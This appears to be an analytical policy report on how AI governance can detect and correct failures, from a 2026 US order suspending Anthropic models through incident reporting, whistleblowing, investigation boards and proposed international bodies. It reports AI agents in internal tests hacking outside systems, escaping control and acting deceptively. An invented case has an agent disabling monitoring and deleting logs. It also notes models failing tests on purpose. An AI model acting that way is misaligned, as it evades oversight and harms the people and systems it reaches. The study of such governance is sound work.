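The fastest enforcement came from a single government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

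Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Amazon researchers reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the order as the end of a 24-hour scramble. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

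It is doubtful that there was much of an error to correct. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including several older and smaller ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the government withdrew a model worldwide over an ability that anyone could get elsewhere. Rasser notes that it remains unclear whether any third party had validated the original claim.

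Anthropic and the government then worked on a remedy. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

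The legal basis was also uncertain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. When a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so whether anything has been exported is debatable. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. Rasser also describes months of hostility between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Some people would see this hostility as the real motive for the order, but his argument does not depend on it.

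The order shows that a government can stop a frontier model worldwide within hours if the developer is in its territory. An international body could hardly match that speed. But foreign users, companies and governments lost access because of a decision they had no part in and no obvious way to appeal. The government also had no milder remedy ready, such as requiring a fix within a week. It later used requests as well as orders. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

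The June case concerned misuse by people, which outsiders can demonstrate by finding a jailbreak. Misalignment in an internal test is harder for a government to act on, because it may not know the test is happening.

### Companies that slow themselves down

Companies sometimes halt releases on their own initiative. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI found the problem before release and accepted a commercial loss. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

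On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company would use the time for security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

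The main argument for voluntary action is that companies can act on what they know immediately, without waiting for a legislature or a treaty. They can also try a precaution before anyone knows whether it should be a rule, and drop it easily if it should not. Governments may later copy the precautions that work. For example, the voluntary pause in gene research in 1974 led to official American guidelines within two years.

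However, a pause by one company does little to slow the whole field. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. This is plausible because competitors keep training and much of Anthropic's own research continues. The estimate comes from a model rather than observation, and postponement is only one measure of a pause's value. Six weeks of work could matter a great deal if it fixed a serious security flaw. Still, the estimate suggests that a voluntary delay by one company would give institutions little extra time to catch up.

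Commercial pressure can also work against correcting failures. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned management, months before the Hugging Face breach, that nobody was monitoring new models adequately during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its conduct may have improved, or it may be easier to delay a model after a public embarrassment.

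### Who checks whether the remedy worked

OpenAI admitted to another intrusion by its agents on 20 September, weeks after it had announced new safeguards, according to Görgen. The safeguards may still have prevented other failures, but nobody outside the company has a standing right to find out whether they did.

The best example of an outside check involves Anthropic, which published a risk report in August. In November METR, using internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It found that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, and that the August report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold its own safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress.

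This looks like a correction in about three months, which is fast by the standards of most treaties. However, Anthropic attributed the decision to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to its observations of current models, so it is unclear how much METR's criticism contributed. METR could also see the data only because Anthropic let it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement.

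The American government's tests are even harder to check. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which officials would examine frontier models before release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but had no plans to publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it, but the administration was still refusing in early November.

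Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test could help a developer train a model to pass it or show an attacker which dangers officials know about. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the procedure, including who decides and how a company can appeal. Scientists who might spot a flaw in the framework currently cannot read it, and the companies that can read it have little reason to complain if it is too lenient.

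## Design studies: ways to build correction into AI rules

Governments have already written parts of a correction loop for AI into law, mainly in the European Union and California. Other parts exist only as proposals or in other industries. Each part needs an event that triggers it, someone who has to act, a deadline, and enough power to make the action effective.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

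Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models have to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, sets specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, including an analysis of the root cause once it has one, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

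California's law, SB 53, has a much narrower trigger. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

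The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common format for incident reports in 2025. The format has 29 items, most of them optional, and nobody has to use it. Its main advantage is that it has a place for near misses, because the OECD also defines "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | OECD format |
|---|---|---|---|
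| Who reports | Companies that sign the code | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Anyone who chooses to |
| First deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |
| Near misses | Only as background to a serious incident | No duty to report | Included as hazards |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | None |

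The Hugging Face breach is a good test of these rules. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the EU code, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the breach, five days after linking its agents to it. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then.

An earlier report might have prevented the agents from taking data from Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI staff discovered the takeover of Artifactory, the company's internal software store, on 5 July. If the company had classed it then as a serious breach by its own model, the EU code would have required a report by 10 July. But managers missed its significance at the time, so they would probably not have classed it that way. A near-miss rule therefore needs a trigger that requires little judgement.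 For example, a company could have three days to report any agent that reaches a network it was barred from or gains administrator rights that nobody gave it.

Such a rule might produce too many reports for anyone to read. Incidents in the OECD's monitor rose from about 400 to over 7,900 between 2019 and 2024, according to the World Internet Conference. However, the monitor relies on news stories, and journalists were also paying more attention to AI. Serious near misses in testing seem to be much rarer. OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A small team could read 80 reports from each large developer.

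Companies also need a reason to report. SB 53's fines apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine is less than one day's revenue for a company of that size. The EU's fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue is about 11 days' worth for any company large enough that 3 per cent exceeds the €15 million minimum.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and better security throughout development. Both changes would help, but neither would have been enough in July, because OpenAI's staff had already noticed the agents and no rule required them to tell anyone outside the company.

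### Letting outsiders in before release

An outside evaluator may notice problems that a company's own staff have come to accept. The evaluator needs access early enough to cover internal testing, which is when the Hugging Face breach happened. Under the EU code, companies run short evaluations at fixed points in a model's development, which they can define by time, computing power or stage of training. A regulator could give outside evaluators the right to test the model and see logs at the same points, with a week's notice.

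SB 53 only requires a large developer to publish its approach to outside assessment and how far outsiders took part in assessing each new model. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsiders took part.

Evaluators may also depend on the companies they examine. Under the EU code, evaluators are independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. People could reasonably disagree about whether METR's free use of OpenAI's models counts as dependence. A public fund financed by a levy on all large developers would avoid this question.

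### Staff who raise concerns

Evaluators learn a lot from the company employees who work with them, and companies have a legitimate interest in what those employees share. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, and at least by one side's account, the dispute was over the limits on such sharing. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the breach, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

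OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or the breach.

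The researchers dispute this. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was told orally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang was told that the reason was access to an executive's email, which Wang said the company had granted for recruiting and had not removed when asked. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access.

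The public statements do not settle who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the information it wants to protect, but a company that wanted to silence critics would also refuse to give details. An outside body could resolve this by examining the evidence in private.

Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can issue a temporary order while the case continues. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

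However, the law's special protection covers disclosures to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the relevant authority. It does not list outside evaluators, so messages to METR might not qualify even if Korbak's account is entirely correct. The protection also covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer who maintained a software store and found agents leaving each other messages there might not be covered, though other California laws protect employees more generally.

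The people who led the drafting of the EU code wanted the AI Office, which supervises the largest models, to open its own channel for anonymous disclosures. The European Commission opened one in November 2025. An international body could open a similar channel for staff in every member country. Written agreements with evaluators could also specify in advance what employees may tell the evaluators. The channel would still fail if a national court allowed a company to sue an employee for using it, so members would have to change their laws too.

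### Finding the cause

An AI company's report on its own failure is not independent, so one alternative is an investigation board like those in aviation. Any serious incident or unauthorised access to an outsider's computers could trigger an inquiry. Within 24 hours, the board would order the company to copy its logs to storage that neither the AI agents nor the company's staff could alter. Investigators would have the right to read the logs within three days. They would publish first findings after 30 days and finish within about 90, because the company might replace the model soon afterwards. They could make recommendations but not impose fines.

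The 24-hour order matters because evidence disappears. The European Commission is concerned that useful information is often scattered and that systems may overwrite it before the company knows anything is wrong, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies therefore need to record it continuously.

The United States had a similar board for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, founded in 2022. It could not compel companies to hand over evidence, but it still produced a report in 2024 that severely criticized Microsoft's security. In January 2025 the government dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. A board for AI would need fixed terms for its members and legal powers that no single government could cancel.

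Designers also have to choose between liability and a no-blame inquiry, whose findings courts cannot use to punish anyone. California chose liability when it sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). OpenAI said that it had improved safety since the summer.

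The suit illustrates how liability can get a company to admit failures, but also how the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a strong reason to disclose only what the law requires. California Attorney General Bonta's investigators got OpenAI to admit to the 80 losses of control, which METR's invited inquiry had not covered. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

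To soften this, EU rules state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Lawyers at act legal are not sure the principle will hold in practice. A regulator can still use the facts in a report without treating it as an admission.

A better compromise would treat logs and interviews differently. Protection from blame encourages people to talk, but it isn't needed to obtain logs. A board could therefore compel disclosure of the logs and leave courts free to demand them too, while keeping what staff say in interviews out of court. The protection would not cover anyone who had destroyed records or knowingly ignored an order to stop. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's tests continue would then have a reason to explain their decision honestly, and Hugging Face could still sue.

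### Thresholds, annexes and expiry dates

Once investigators know the cause, somebody has to decide what to do, and making part of that decision in advance saves time. One way to do so is to set a capability threshold, a level of measured AI ability at which a stated duty begins. For example, if a model can break into a well-defended network without help, the developer might have to keep it on isolated computers until an outside evaluator has checked the safeguards. Once the evaluator had measured that ability, the developer would have to act within days, and nobody would need to negotiate about that model.

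Under the EU code, companies also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. Regulators can then prepare before the model exists, which could shorten the response by months.

Thresholds can fail if a model does badly on a test on purpose or if the test doesn't measure the ability that matters. They can also fail because the developer controls them. Under SB 53, large developers define their own thresholds and face fines for breaking their safety frameworks. But a company can change a threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

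Many laws use computing power instead, because officials can check it before a model is finished. The EU presumes that a model needs extra supervision if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU code expected the extra duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the limit within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the limit.

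A limit meant to pick out the most advanced models should rise as companies use more computing power, but one meant to catch models with a particular dangerous ability should fall as better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach it. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations to acquire such an ability, and the requirement halves every year. After three years, 1.25 × 10^25 operations would be enough, and the model would fall well below a limit that had risen with the frontier. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller or less advanced developers might later pose catastrophic risks, and that another law might then be needed. An international agreement would probably need two limits, one for each purpose.

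Putting technical details in an annex lets experts update them without renegotiating the whole law. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure itself unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within about three months. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model every year but can only recommend changes, which the legislature then has to pass.

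The FDA has gone further with medical devices. Rost describes how it lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes to an AI device and, if the plan is approved, make those changes without a new application. An AI treaty could also include pre-approved changes, such as a formula that lowers a limit as training becomes more efficient. But the FDA's experience is mostly with narrow systems, and none of the more than 1,250 AI devices it had authorised by early 2025 used generative AI.

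Scheduled reviews make an institution look for errors even when nobody has complained. The chairs recommended reviewing the EU code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a long time in AI, but a company also needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes a model.

An expiry date is stricter, because the rule ends unless somebody renews it. A rule can therefore end by accident. A 2015 American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute in Congress, though few lawmakers wanted it to end. They took about six weeks to restore it. Expiry dates are safer on permissions than on restrictions, because a developer whose licence to release a powerful model lapses has a strong reason to seek renewal, while there may be nobody who pushes hard to restore a lapsed safety rule.

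### Staged release and orders to pause

In a staged release, a developer gives a model first to its own testers, then to vetted partners, and then to everyone. The developer moves to the next stage only if the model's failures stay below a set limit. A staged release shows how the model behaves in ordinary use, which is harder for a model to distinguish from a test.

A trial only finds failures common enough to occur during it. If an agent does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 10 per cent chance of including one such failure. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 300,000 tasks. Somebody also has to recognise the failure, so the trial needs independent logs as well as many users.

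The overseer needs to be able to order a pause if a dangerous failure appears after release. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in the United Nations University's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* that no automated market system should operate on a national or continental scale without a prior stress test and a named regulator empowered to withdraw it. Naming the regulator prevents several agencies from each assuming that another will act.

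The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 suggests a better procedure for ordering a pause. A duty officer could issue an order within hours, but would have to give written reasons and choose the mildest measure that would work, such as disabling one feature. The order would expire after 14 days unless a panel confirmed it, and the developer could appeal in the meantime. An officer might still act too quickly or be too cautious to act, and the expiry date limits only the harm from acting too quickly.

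A regulator can also bar a company from its market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a model or have the company withdraw it. This gives Europe influence over foreign companies that want its customers. But this power has little effect on a model that a company uses only internally, and OpenAI's main research model was never for sale. Only the government of the country where the developer operates can reliably stop internal training or testing, so an international body would depend on that government to carry out its orders.

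### Correcting the overseer

SB 53 also shows how an overseer can fail to look for its own mistakes. The annual review covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which did not include the Hugging Face breach. Journalists and OpenAI pointed out weaknesses in the law before the first review was due in January 2027. A review should start with the cases that the rules missed, whichever definition was responsible.

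An AI body could publish a record of its errors every six months, listing the incidents it missed, its false alarms, and how long each correction took. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of incidents, but only those that developers or the public reported and the office reviewed, so the summary cannot show what the office missed. Outside auditors could estimate how many incidents an AI body missed by comparing a sample of company logs with the reports it received. The auditors should answer to someone other than the head of the body, and the body's members should have to reply to them publicly within a fixed time.

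People affected by a decision also need to be able to challenge it, and Rost found that AI governance is often weak on this point. An appeals panel could include members from countries that use frontier models but do not develop them. Without such a panel, these countries would suffer from both reckless releases and unnecessary bans but have no say in either.

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, which can happen without bribery. Few people understand both frontier models and public policy, and they change jobs often. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists contributors who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, and the office needs people who understand the law.

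The EU code's chairs want more such hiring. They recommend much higher pay and active recruitment, and praise the UK AI Security Institute for attracting staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This would make the regulator more competent, but also more dependent on people who have friends, and perhaps future employers, in the industry. Waiting periods before staff can join a company they have inspected would help, though long ones would discourage good candidates. Publishing who met whom and rotating inspectors between companies have smaller drawbacks.

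One state can also capture an international body by paying most of its budget or supplying most of its experts. It would help to cap each member's share of both and to adopt a voting rule, similar to the ozone treaty's, that requires separate majorities among countries that develop frontier models and countries that do not. However, the United States and China might each refuse to join a body they could not block, so designers may have to accept some capture in exchange for membership.

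### An invented incident

In a case that combines these parts, a developer releases a coding agent that has learned in training to finish faster by switching off customers' monitoring software. The agent also deletes the log entries that would reveal this.

| Date in 2028 | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Error begins | The developer releases the agent |
| 2 May | Detect | A customer compares the agent's logs with a separate network record and finds gaps |
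| 8 May | Report | The developer, which confirmed the cause of the gaps on 4 May, meets its five-day deadline |
| 9 May | Decide | A duty officer orders the developer to block the agent's access to monitoring software |
| 10 May | Enforce | The block takes effect, and a panel confirms it within 14 days |
| 7 June | Diagnose | The investigation board finds that training rewarded speed, and that two other developers train agents the same way |
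| 1 July | Decide | Experts propose an annex requiring logs that agents cannot change |
| 27 August | Check | Evaluators finish comparing 60 days of separate records from customers using a retrained agent |
| 30 August | Decide | The period for members to object to the annex ends |
| 1 October | Enforce | The new rule applies to every developer |

The agent was harmful for 121 days before the block, and detection took 113 of them, or 93 per cent. If the institution had responded twice as fast, it would have saved four days. If customers had to compare separate records every month, somebody would probably have found the gaps by 10 February, and the lag would have been about 39 days.

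Correcting the rule took 265 days. Detection was still the longest step, but the response took 152 days, mostly to propose the annex and wait for objections. If the new rule required ratification, that would be by far the longest step. At the pace of the 1990 ozone amendment, which took 25 months, the rule would take effect at the end of September 2030. Frequent checks therefore help most with stopping a particular agent, but fixing the rules quickly requires an annex procedure.

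These dates depend on everyone cooperating. The customer kept a separate record, the developer reported honestly, and its government enforced the order. If the government had refused, the institution would have identified the problem but been unable to correct it, as happened to the nuclear inspectors in North Korea.

### Rules that are easy to change can also get weaker

A procedure that lets experts tighten a rule in three months may let lobbyists loosen it just as quickly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Critics thought it was giving in to industry. Both explanations could be true, and the Commission would follow the same procedure in either case.

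One response is to make rules harder to loosen than to tighten, for instance by requiring a larger majority. But some rules deserve to be loosened, as the early limits on gene research did, and governments will hesitate to adopt a strict rule if they know they can never undo it. It would be better to require the same kind of evidence for loosening a rule as for tightening it, publish that evidence, and have the outside auditors check a year later whether the predicted effects appeared. An emergency could justify a temporary restriction before the evidence is complete, but it is much harder to think of one that would justify suddenly removing a safeguard.

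Slow procedures do not prevent weakening either, since lobbyists can weaken a law before it passes. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. According to Pho, Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks the governor should have signed the first.

The objection about legitimacy is more serious. A legislature debates in public and voters can remove its members, while few people will read a technical annex. Yet changing one number in that annex might decide whether a company can release a product or a hospital can use it. As Ziosi describes it, SB 53 addresses the dilemma of acting too early or too late by requiring companies to disclose evidence first, which then informs later rules. This approach is easier to justify to the public but does little about dangers that arise before those rules exist.

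A sensible division of power would let officials act quickly only when their decision is narrow and temporary. Experts could change technical details within limits set by elected governments, and those governments could block a change within a fixed period. Anything broader, such as a new duty or a ban on a whole class of models, would need the governments' active consent. The institution would respond slowly to kinds of danger nobody had anticipated, but an institution that could impose any rule on any country within weeks would be very difficult to correct.

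## Proposals for an international body that sets standards and inspects

Somebody has to run the reporting channels, investigation boards and annexes that make up a correction loop. People have proposed dozens of international bodies that might do it. Most of the proposals give much more detail about the body's powers over companies and governments than about how it would fix its own mistakes.

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 early proposals and identifies seven kinds of institution. Some would build scientific consensus, as the UN's AI panel now does. Others would coordinate national rules, enforce standards or bans, respond to emergencies, carry out joint research, share AI's benefits, or help governments reach political agreement. One body can do several of these jobs. For example, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023)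 describes an organisation that would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and possibly monitor compliance.

Maas and Villalobos consider it an open question how such a body should update its own mandate. They also warn that governments increasingly prefer to adapt existing institutions and sign non-binding agreements. The Paris Declaration and the White House accord of 2026 fit that pattern, although China set up a new organisation the same year.

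### An "IAEA for AI"

In the best-known proposal, from May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested an authority like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. The authority would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. They did not specify its members, voting rules or budget.

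Altman has since suggested something more modest. In July 2026 he called for a "simple framework" built around a US-led forum, according to *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026). Chesterman and Hall want a global agency instead, because they think AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, had already designed such an agency. It would mainly prohibit weapons that work without meaningful human control and AI systems that people might be unable to control or contain. It would also trace "rogue" AI to those responsible and give early warning of emergencies. Both services would have been useful to Hugging Face in July 2026, when it did not know for several days whose agents had attacked it. Chesterman would have a board of governors supervise the agency continuously, as the IAEA's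 board does, instead of leaving supervision to an annual conference.

Another version, by Gutierrez, includes a procedure for correcting the body's decisions. Member states would decide by a supermajority, and a technical secretariat would issue "red notices" about dangerous AI. A developer or a member state could challenge a notice before an arbitration board. This would help the body discover false alarms, but not failures to issue a notice, since nobody would appeal against those.

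The most far-reaching proposal, from Turchin and colleagues, is a control agency that would be "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". Popper's objection to concentrated power applies fully to such an agency.

Copying the IAEA closely would also exempt the wrong countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only what countries without nuclear weapons declare. An AI treaty on the same pattern would inspect every country except the United States and China. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

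Supporters of an international body often point to other dangers that governments have managed together. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW), argue that people have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

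The most hopeful precedent comes from infectious disease. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980, during the Cold War. But neither country gained anything from having smallpox at home, whereas both the United States and China expect to gain a great deal from AI. Since 2007, binding rules have required governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. But the WHO still cannot enter a country without permission, and its international team investigating the origins of COVID-19 reached Wuhan only in January 2021, a year after the outbreak became public. These precedents show that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger, but they give much less reason to expect a government to let inspectors in when their findings might embarrass it.

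### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for civilian AI, then audit each country's laws and its ability to enforce them. A country that passed the audit would receive a certificate. The organization would leave governments to inspect companies.

The standards could require each country to license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A company would have to describe its training plans to the national regulator before starting. The rules would therefore cover unreleased research prototypes, like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

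Certified countries would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country chips. Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement of these trade rules a condition of certification. Governments usually find it hard to agree to punish a country that breaks a treaty, but here the punishment would happen by default unless they organised to prevent it. The drawback is that if one very large market left the system, others might follow.

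Two existing organisations inspired many of these proposals. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, is a model because other countries can turn away the airlines of a country that fails its audits. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does something similar for money laundering. Experts from other countries review a government's laws against 40 recommendations and rate its performance on 11 practical outcomes. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them.

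The FATF is also an unusually good example of self-correction. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 without a treaty, and it can change its recommendations without ratification. It adopted rules on terrorist financing about seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2013 it made practical outcomes a central part of its reviews, having recognised that a country could pass all the right laws and hardly use them.

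Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The figure mostly measures what governments have written into law, and they accept that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. They also cite civil aviation accidents, which fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, though better aircraft explain some of that improvement.

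The trade sanctions look much weaker if the United States fails certification. It has no binding federal safety standards for frontier models, so an honest auditor in late 2026 would probably have to refuse it a certificate. Members would then have to block products made with the help of American AI, which by now include a large share of the world's software. They would also lose any leverage over chips, since American companies design most of the best ones. Few governments would block those products, and the US government knows this. Certification could work well for countries with small AI industries, but those countries pose the least danger.

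Audits of regulators can also miss bad decisions by good ones. For example, the FAA had plenty of staff and adequate laws when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, countries could partly remedy this by running their own checks alongside the international ones, as the FAA already does with foreign aviation regulators.

They expect the organisation to revise its standards regularly, and they note that the 10^24 figure would need adjusting. It is already a tenth of the European Union's limit and a hundredth of California's. But they set no timetable for revisions and no rule for deciding on them.

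### What governments have put forward

On 21 September 2026 a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. The 22 people who signed that day represented the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland had two signatories, its president and its prime minister. Leaders of other countries could still add their names.

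The first two points of the Call cover safety testing by companies, and common standards and incident reporting among governments. In its third point, the Call asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The power to convene states is modest, because nothing in the Call would oblige a developer to stop while governments talked, even though a meeting can start within days. Someone would also have to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, and at present the developer usually knows first. A guaranteed meeting would still have some value. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that someone had taken over its software store, and the breach came six days later. No government had a procedure for bringing officials together in that time.

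Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went a little further. He told the UN General Assembly that governments should consider a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). The ozone treaty began with a framework convention. Balakrishnan also said that the world may need a body with some functions of the IAEA and of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for communications. He thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common legal framework.

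*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, had already recommended quickly negotiating a framework convention, partly because existing efforts did not seem on track to detect or prevent unacceptably dangerous AI. Whitfield's earlier version would add an inspectorate, mainly for military AI, and a parliamentary assembly to supervise the treaty's work.

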